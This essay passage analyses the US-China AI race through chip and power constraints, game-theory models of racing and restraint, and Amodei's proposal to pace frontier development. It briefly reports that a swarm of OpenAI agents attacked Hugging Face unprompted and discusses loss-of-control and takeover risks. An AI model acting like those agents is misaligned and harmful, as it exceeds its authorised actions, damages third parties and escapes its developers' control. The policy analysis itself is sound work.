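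The more basic objection is that China does not have enough chips to use its electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 1.5 million chips Huawei expects to make in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts. Matching Nvidia's output for the year would take about 48 gigawatts and 39 million Huawei chips of average performance. These figures are rough because newer chips will differ in efficiency, but they show that chips are the greater constraint. China might be able to find 48 gigawatts, but Huawei cannot make 39 million chips.

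Heffernan's own estimate supports this objection. He calculates that the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. The eight-to-one comparison also overstates what AI developers gain. New power plants serve the whole economy, and capacity measures peak output, which is much higher than a solar farm's average output over a year.

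His argument works better as a warning to the United States. Developers can't use chips without power, yet customs records count a chip as American compute when it arrives in the country, even if there is no electricity to run it. If enough chips had to wait for electricity, the real American lead would be smaller than Epoch's 72 percent suggests. Tencent's Yao Shunyu also considers electricity supply one of China's main strengths, and chip production and software its main bottlenecks, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*.

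American companies are finding ways to get electricity without relying on the grid. Semafor's *China's green energy exports to US grow* reports that Chevron has agreed to sell electricity to Microsoft for a planned data centre in Texas, as technology companies turn to natural gas. The United States is also importing more Chinese batteries and green-energy equipment, so it is relying partly on its rival to relieve its electricity shortage.

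### The scarcest inputs today

The main physical limit for the United States is how fast developers can get power to new data centres. This limit has not yet stopped the expansion, since the American share of new compute was still rising in the first half of 2026. The computing power of newly sold chips worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and demand still exceeds supply. American companies therefore compete with one another for chips, even though they receive most of the world's output.

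Money may soon become a second limit on the United States. In June 2026, Juniewicz projected that the capital expenditure of the five largest American spenders would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. Their investors would then have more say over the pace, especially if AI revenue disappointed them.

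China is short of advanced chips, mainly because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory. By 2028, the weakness of its processors should matter more. Chinese AI companies also have less income to invest. Epoch estimates that the six leading ones have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But more money would not quickly get them much more compute, because new memory factories take years to reach full production and China cannot legally buy the best foreign chips.

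Part of China's shortage results from Beijing's own policy. Heffernan cites a Reuters report, based on two sources, that regulators had told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips. Those projects cannot use even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows China to buy. Beijing is giving up some compute now to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

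## Why might a leading state keep racing when racing is dangerous?

The United States has better models than China and several times as much compute, so it seems to have room to slow down. Whether it actually can depends on what each government wants and what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers two simple ways to describe the problem.

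In both pictures, each state either races or holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the contest that supporters of racing usually have in mind with payoffs like these, where the leader's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better:

| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Leader races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

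One explanation is the prisoner's dilemma. If the follower holds back, the leader gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the follower races, the leader gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The leader does better by racing in either case, and the follower can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who oppose racing, think the real payoffs look more like this:

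| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Leader races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one could leave to catch a hare. A state still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does best to hold back if its rival does. Either outcome can last, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

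The dispute is over whether a state would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma it prefers to race alone (payoffs of 4 against 3), and in the stag hunt it prefers mutual restraint (5 against 3).

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but their sizes matter once a state is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose the leader thinks the follower will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so the leader should hold back if p is above one third. If racing alone were worth 4.5 instead of 3, the ranking would be the same, but p would have to be above two thirds. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still race if neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

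### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much safety a team would give up to finish first. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety slows the team by one unit, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

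A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The follower would then win and avoid disaster with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stays behind only if

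(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With no lead, it chooses 0.

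The e in this condition comes from the follower's payoffs, so the leader takes more risk when the follower is more desperate not to lose, even if the leader's own feelings have not changed. The leader could therefore take fewer risks if it made its victory less frightening to the follower, for example by credibly promising to share the benefits.

Armstrong and his colleagues also concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, because teams that know they are almost level cut safety drastically. In a simple case, enmity is 1 and each of two teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third, so average safety is one third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If neither team knows even its own capability, each has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety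 raises that chance by only the same small amount. The best choice is then a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent.

### Pacing without an agreement

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot respond to each other, but real developers watch their rivals and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that situation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examining when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

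Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, stays the same or rises as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold.

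Each firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing profile, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing profile. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader waits for it unless capabilities are already so far above the threshold that waiting isn't worthwhile. Once they are level, both firms advance along the threshold. A leader that paces this way gives up its whole lead, whereas Amodei wants the United States to slow down only as far as its lead allows.

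Suppose both firms start level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β), and each dollar of current profit is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger as the effective hazard, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is worth under the true, changing one. Racing is then worth

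1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that racing brings. Pacing is better for both firms when racing adds at least as much danger as it adds profit growth.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.9. The extra growth is 0.5, which is less than the hazard, so pacing is better. It is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345. Whether the firms will actually pace depends on which of three ranges the hazard falls in:

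| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not the racing profile |

When the hazard is low, both firms earn more by racing. Either can guarantee itself the racing payoff by always racing, because it is then never behind and faces the same danger whatever its rival does. No threat or promise can therefore make it stop. The model includes only the firms' own losses, so racing may still pose a dilemma for everyone else even though it poses none for the firms.

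The upper limit is higher because a firm gains less from slowing down when its rival races regardless. If it slows down, it loses (1 − g)α in growth, and its rival's capability keeps reducing its profit at the full rate.

In the middle range, the firms are in a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe for good. If the rival never slows down, the leader gets 0.3396 from slowing down, compared with 0.3448 from racing from the start. So a firm convinced that its rival will always race also races to avoid a 1.5 percent loss, even though two level firms would each gain 16 percent by pacing together.

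The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see what its rival is doing. If firms can see only the models their rivals release, one of them can race in secret for as long as it takes to release a model. Its rival keeps pacing during this delay, so the cheating firm gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. If g is 0.5, six months of secret racing would produce a lead of three months of full-speed development. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing breaks down if the delay is longer than about 0.6 time units. A firm racing against a paused rival would more than triple its profit in that period. Both firms would still prefer mutual pacing, but each would cheat, so secrecy turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

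This result is compatible with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different uses of information. Armstrong's teams use it once, to work out how much safety they must give up to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it continually to catch cheats, and the prospect of being caught deters cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, track their unreleased models. For governments, the comparison suggests that seeing whether a rival is keeping its word helps more than knowing exactly how far behind it is.

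Fudenberg and Koh interpret the players as firms and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Some of the model's assumptions fit states badly. A rival's lead only reduces a player's profits, while a government may fear that it would result in military defeat. The safety threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the players do, so they cannot raise it faster by moving compute to safety research.

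### When the leader pauses and the follower sprints

In their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states directly and allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing. The race is to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant mental work. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses is slower but can still win. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins.

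Four other numbers determine the outcome:

- the leader's capability advantage;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- uncertainty, which makes the outcome depend less on capability and speed.

The preprint describes the last of these as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible. However, one of the two states always wins in its formulas, so the number measures how much the outcome of the race depends on luck.

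Depending on these numbers, the two states end up in one of four situations. In "Preemption" both race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. In "Trust" either of those outcomes can last, as in the stag hunt. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races. The preprint's formulas give the following results for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (set at 0.1):

| Cost of catastrophe | States are level | Leader is ahead by 0.2 |
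|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the cost of catastrophe is 2 and the follower races, pausing reduces the leader's chance of winning to 62 percent. But it also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to just under 6 percent, because only a victory by the follower is then dangerous. The leader therefore benefits from pausing. The follower races because its chance of winning rises from 12 percent to 38 percent when the leader pauses.

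American opponents of a slowdown fear this outcome, in which the United States holds back and China sprints. In the model, this could happen, but the leader could still be right to pause. Both this model and Armstrong's imply that a larger lead makes restraint easier. When the states are level, a state that expects its rival to race will pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be almost nine times as bad as a safe win would be good. With the same expectation and a lead of 0.2, the leader will pause if that ratio is above about 1.4.

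Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would move the world down this table. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, the government safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence consists mostly of public statements and new institutions. Trump's refusal to slow down suggests that he still sees the cost as too low to justify slowing, or that he expects China to race regardless. Two of the preprint's authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

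The model leaves out several things that could change its results, as the preprint acknowledges. In the model, states choose only once, and the race ends when one of them builds ASI. A real loser might keep going and build its own dangerous system, in which case the leader's pause would prevent less harm.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

These models assume that players calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

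Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more for that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won a prize worth £2. But the winner could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

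The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but about 56 percent of choices were Unsafe in both groups. In a 10 percent group that they added later, 64 percent of choices were Unsafe. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices, and it did not.

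The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, and it is fragile. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, one step would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to 57 percent. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly.

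The rival's last move was a much better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the version of the analysis. This fits a trust dilemma, in which each side does what it expects the other to do. But the researchers did not assign rivals' moves or positions at random, so they cannot show that either caused the next choice.

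The experiment is also a poor guide to how governments would act. The stakes were a few pounds, and only the winner could suffer a setback. In all three models, the main reason for restraint is the danger of a disaster that hurts both sides, which the experiment did not include.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument for racing from four beliefs: developers can build AGI soon; whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state; it matters enormously which state that is; and the rival is already racing, or soon will be. For someone who holds all four, wrongly holding back could mean permanent rule by a hostile power.

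Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the American version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, writing that the survival of the free world would be at stake. The argument is stronger if AI speeds up its own development, because a small lead could then become permanent.

Supporters of racing also cite distrust. Even if both governments would prefer to slow down together, neither can easily see what the other's laboratories are doing, and Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden work shows that it is reasonable to fear the other side might keep working in secret. Critics of a pause also point to Chinese companies' stated goals. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. Pethokoukis concluded that a ban in the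 United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

Supporters of racing can also argue that it reduces safety less than it seems to. Researchers trying to make AI systems act as their developers intend need advanced models to study and, increasingly, to help with the research. If safety research depends on these models, slowing their development would slow that research too. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the safety threshold would rise more slowly whenever the firms slowed down, so pacing would gain them much less.

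Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that winning the race may not let a state dominate its rivals. A state with very advanced AI could probably dominate one with today's AI, but it might not be able to dominate a rival that is only slightly behind. The rival could also keep the gap small by stealing the leader's models, or attack the leader's data centres. They concede that self-improving AI might produce a large lead anyway. But the faster AI improves itself, the more likely its owners are to lose control of it, and a government that loses control of its AI gains no advantage from it.

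Developing AI twice as fast gives safety researchers half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their research consists of tests that tell a developer when to stop, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Neither point is conclusive. If stronger models make safety researchers more than twice as productive, the shorter time could still be enough. Nobody has measured this well, and the answer may differ between kinds of safety research.

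### The case against racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the beliefs that drive states to race are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, its rivals have a strong motive to go to war before that happens. And a system powerful enough to defeat a great power may be too powerful for its owner to control. They concluded that the two leading states face a trust dilemma and should prefer mutual restraint.

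*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the newest version of the argument, adds that the United States might lose the race it started. It also explains in more detail how a race could lead to war. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each go to war expecting to win. Either might also fear that the other's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues respond that even mistaken fears could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

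Solving the technical problem of controlling AI would remove only some of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways AI that does what its owners want could still lead to disaster. For instance, a small group could use it to seize power, or people could hand over more and more decisions to machines because their competitors were doing so. Protecting against these dangers depends on laws, institutions and treaties, which take longer to develop than a race allows.

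A supporter of racing can accept all of this and still favor racing, because most of these dangers exist even if China races alone. American restraint would remove only part of the risk and would add the risk of Chinese domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing makes China more likely to do so. They argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between the United States and China, and many of the best models were open-weight.

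Some of that evidence is dated, since China now has its reported $295 billion programme. But Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, which matches Kyle Chan's account of Chinese policymakers' priorities. Wu's plan for Alibaba suggests otherwise, though it is better evidence of a company's ambitions than of a government's. Leonard Dung is an author of all three recent papers against racing cited here, including the one by Roussel and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

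The case against racing is weakest when a rival will race whatever the leader does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stag hunt, the leader should then race too, because its payoff is 1 if it races and 0 if it doesn't. They don't accept that conclusion, partly because human extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival, a difference their payoffs don't reflect. A government that considers extinction and domination equally bad would have reason to race against such a rival even if it agreed with them about every danger.

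## How long could a leader slow down before it was overtaken?

A state that expects its rival to race regardless can still slow down for a while if it is far enough ahead. Amodei based his September 2026 proposal on this possibility. He gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

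His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic said it would do this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

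Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In a passage that Qian quotes, he therefore calls for that lead to be as large as possible.

Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November 2026 and outlined a proposed law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the essay's main proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, submit it to independent tests, give evaluators access, and meet safety thresholds before going further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.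 Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic had already adopted a weaker version of the waiting period, 14 days with an exemption for safety work. It had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up at most a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, but about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

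Amodei is also less worried about China in Part 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises him as arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Whether Amodei is right depends on how fast Chinese companies would keep improving if the leader slowed down.

### Why a stopped leader stays ahead longer than its lead

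In Gan's model, a leader that stops has more time before it is overtaken because knowledge diffusion slows as the gap closes. Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, and diffusion adds a share δ of the remaining gap.

If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower draws level after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the raw lead is G/(a + δG) months. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

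catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

When u is zero, the ratio is 1, so a follower that learns nothing from the leader takes exactly as long as the raw lead to catch up. The ratio rises as diffusion becomes more important. Gan's assumed raw lead of 6 months and catch-up time of 12 months give a ratio of 2, which requires a u of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u/(1 + u), or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress.

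That share is sensitive to the assumptions. If the catch-up time is still 12 months, diffusion must supply 94 percent of the follower's progress when the raw lead is 4 months and 58 percent when it is 8.

Some separate evidence suggests that China depends heavily on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* builds on the Institute for Progress's work and estimates that Chinese models would be about twice as far behind if their developers could not follow American laboratories. It compares these developers to cyclists saving energy in the leader's slipstream. The estimate is not directly comparable with Gan's percentage, because it measures how much ground China has made up in total, while Gan's percentage measures how much of China's current progress comes from diffusion.

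### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei proposes slowing down rather than stopping, a case Gan treats separately. If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, the follower never overtakes it, because as the gap narrows, the follower gains less from diffusion and slows down too. If the leader drops below that speed, the follower eventually passes it unless the leader finishes the race first.

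The table applies Gan's formulas to a six-month lead. Both states start at a speed of one point a month, so the gap is six points.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Time to catch a stopped leader | Slowest speed at which the leader stays ahead | Gap after two years at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | Full speed | None (follower passes after 12 months) |
| 50% | 8.3 months | 50% of full speed | 0.8 points |
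| 80% | 12 months | 20% of full speed | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 15.4 months | 10% of full speed | 2.8 points |

Amodei's rule is exactly right if none of the follower's progress comes from the leader. A leader that starts six months ahead and runs at half speed then loses its lead in a year, and the follower passes it. But if diffusion from the leader supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, the leader can run at half speed for two years and still be ahead, even though it will have fallen 12 months behind its original schedule, twice its initial lead.

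A leader that stops can also regain most of its lead. With an 80 percent share, a six-month stop reduces the gap from six points to 1.9. A year after the leader returns to full speed, the gap is back to 5.2, because the follower again relies mainly on what the leader supplies.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead and still become less secure. If it moved at half speed for two years and then stopped, the follower would need about seven months to catch up, compared with 12 if the leader had stopped at the beginning. The leader would have less time to react to a surprise.

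The same formulas show why a permanent ban is harder for one country to sustain alone than a slowdown. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. If American developers stopped for good at some level, a follower doing any research of its own would eventually pass them, so the ban would need Chinese participation to keep such systems from being built.

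### How strong is China without American help?

Gan's fuller model adds growing compute and lets AI speed up research. In that model, the leader normally spends half its compute on capability research, but it could cut that share to 0.86 percent without the follower ever overtaking it. If the leader cut the share to 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

These thresholds are so low because the follower is very weak. Its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. The model assumes that four times the research compute only doubles the speed, so a follower at 13 percent has the equivalent of 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. China probably has more than that. The Institute for Progress estimates that it has a sixteenth of American training compute, which would let Chinese developers do their own research at a quarter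 of the American speed.

Gan also tests stronger followers, all six months behind at the start:

| Speed of follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Implied share of the leader's compute | Time to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.7% | 12 months |
| 27% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 50% | 6 months |

A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is closest to the second case, with a catch-up time of about nine months. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast. At that ratio, the catch-up time is about seven months. A catch-up time of seven to nine months therefore fits the compute estimates better than 12, unless Chinese laboratories get much less out of each chip than American ones.

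The Chinese government could shorten this time further by pooling its companies' chips. *Why America Wins* (AI Futures Project, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. It suggested that China might gather most of its chips into a single national project. That project might have about as much compute as a leading American company, even though the United States has far more in total. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's compute catches up in six months, so the extra time from diffusion disappears.

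Parrack nonetheless suggests that the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Gan's threshold supports this, because two states at the same level that get equally good results from their chips need equal research compute to move at the same speed. Suppose China puts half its compute into research, and the United States, with nine times as much compute in total, matches that amount. The United States would then have (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 17, times as much compute as China left for everything else. This calculation treats American compute as a single pool, but competing companies own it.

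He also argues that pacing may slow a leader only slightly, because racing leads to setbacks. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release. This is a reasonable argument for a modest slowdown, but it can't justify a long one, since avoiding a few setbacks would not make up for a year at half speed.

Theft is a more serious threat to these calculations. If Chinese spies copied a leading American model, most of the gap could close almost immediately, however fast the leader was moving. Parrack thinks pacing would help, since companies could use the time to improve their security. But a leader that slows down before securing its models could lose its lead to theft at any time.

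### When AI does the research

A month's lead is worth more if AI is speeding up its own development. Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project. In the model, the first month covers a little over 1 percent of the distance from start to end, and the last month covers about 25 percent. When the leader finishes, a follower six months behind on the same path still has about 70 percent of the distance to cover. Six months after the leader starts, the same six-month lead amounts to only 10 percent of the distance.

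A leader that stops late in the takeoff gives up far more progress per month than one that stops early, and it faces a follower that is already using AI to speed up its research. But this is also when slowing down would do the most for safety. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger from a full-speed takeoff comes in the second half of the distance, which takes only the last three months.

Gan compares several ways for the leader to slow down while the follower races:

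| Leader's policy | Shortest catch-up time along the way | Catastrophe risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if the follower's programme continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month stop at the start, with safety research | 0 | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on capability, 25% on safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| Research uses only older models | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |
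| Monthly ceiling on risk | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

The percentages are based on an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the leader went through takeoff alone and without slowing down, so only the comparison between policies is informative. Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff works fairly well. A ceiling on risk slows the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up, building equally dangerous systems with less safety research behind them.

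The rule that research must use older models closely resembles Amodei's waiting period. By itself, it reduces the leader's risk from 75 to 68 percent. With a racing follower, it raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent if the first arrival ends the danger, but lowers it slightly if the follower's programme continues. A wait of 60 to 90 days would presumably have a smaller effect than a longer one, and Amodei combines it with other safety measures. Still, the simulation shows that a rule can make American AI safer while increasing the global risk, so the effect of such rules on the race needs separate study.

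The best time to slow down depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts 36 months, the best one-sided stop begins almost 15 months in and lowers the global risk only to 49 percent. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts in which the median takeoff lasts 9 to 18 months, but the chance is one in ten that it lasts longer than 3.6 years in some versions and 15.5 years in others.

Observers also disagree about when AI will begin to automate AI research. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* gives somewhat less than even odds that AI that can fully automate this research will arrive in 2027. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but is less sure how much it will speed up capabilities. If the effect is weak, today's lead will stay about as valuable as it is now, but if it is strong, a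 month's delay will set the leader back much less early on than later. That would favour slowing down before anyone can be certain that it is necessary.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian doubts that better estimates of the lead would settle the matter, because the lead people want grows with every Chinese strength they notice. Qian judges each of these strengths by whether it could change progress at the frontier during a slowdown, and finds that most could not:

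- **Talent:** At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips.
- **Data:** Chinese accounts for only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries start from much the same material. Companies increasingly improve their models in later stages of training, which need specialised data that Chinese laboratories still buy.

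If China is better at putting AI to use, Americans may also feel that they cannot risk their one clear advantage, their lead in frontier capabilities. But slowing capability research would free chips for serving customers, so it need not hold back American adoption.

Qian's argument shows a circularity in demanding a larger lead before slowing down. One way to extend the lead is to develop American AI faster, including by letting it improve itself, which is the process Amodei wants to slow, so a government that races until it feels safe enough to slow down may never do so.

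Some of those who call for a bigger lead also benefit from the fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the threat to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. The threat may still be real, and Transformer accepts that some who invoke it are sincere. Opponents such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argue that any deliberate slowdown helps Beijing, so a larger lead might not change their minds.

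A good reply to Qian is that a government has reason to slow down by less than its measured lead. The measurement could be wrong, because Americans cannot see China's unreleased models and estimates of Chinese compute are very uncertain. The government would also need time to notice a Chinese advance and get its own companies moving again.

But uncertainty justifies only a limited margin. Suppose the lead is between four and eight months, diffusion supplies 80 percent of Chinese progress, and the United States would need three months to notice an advance and respond. On Gan's simpler formula, a stopped leader would stay ahead for 8 to 16 months. A cautious government would plan for eight months, subtract the three it needs to notice and respond, and stop for no more than five. Better information about Chinese laboratories would let it stop for longer. If someone demands just as large a margin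 after the information improves, uncertainty is probably not the real reason, and Qian's diagnosis fits.

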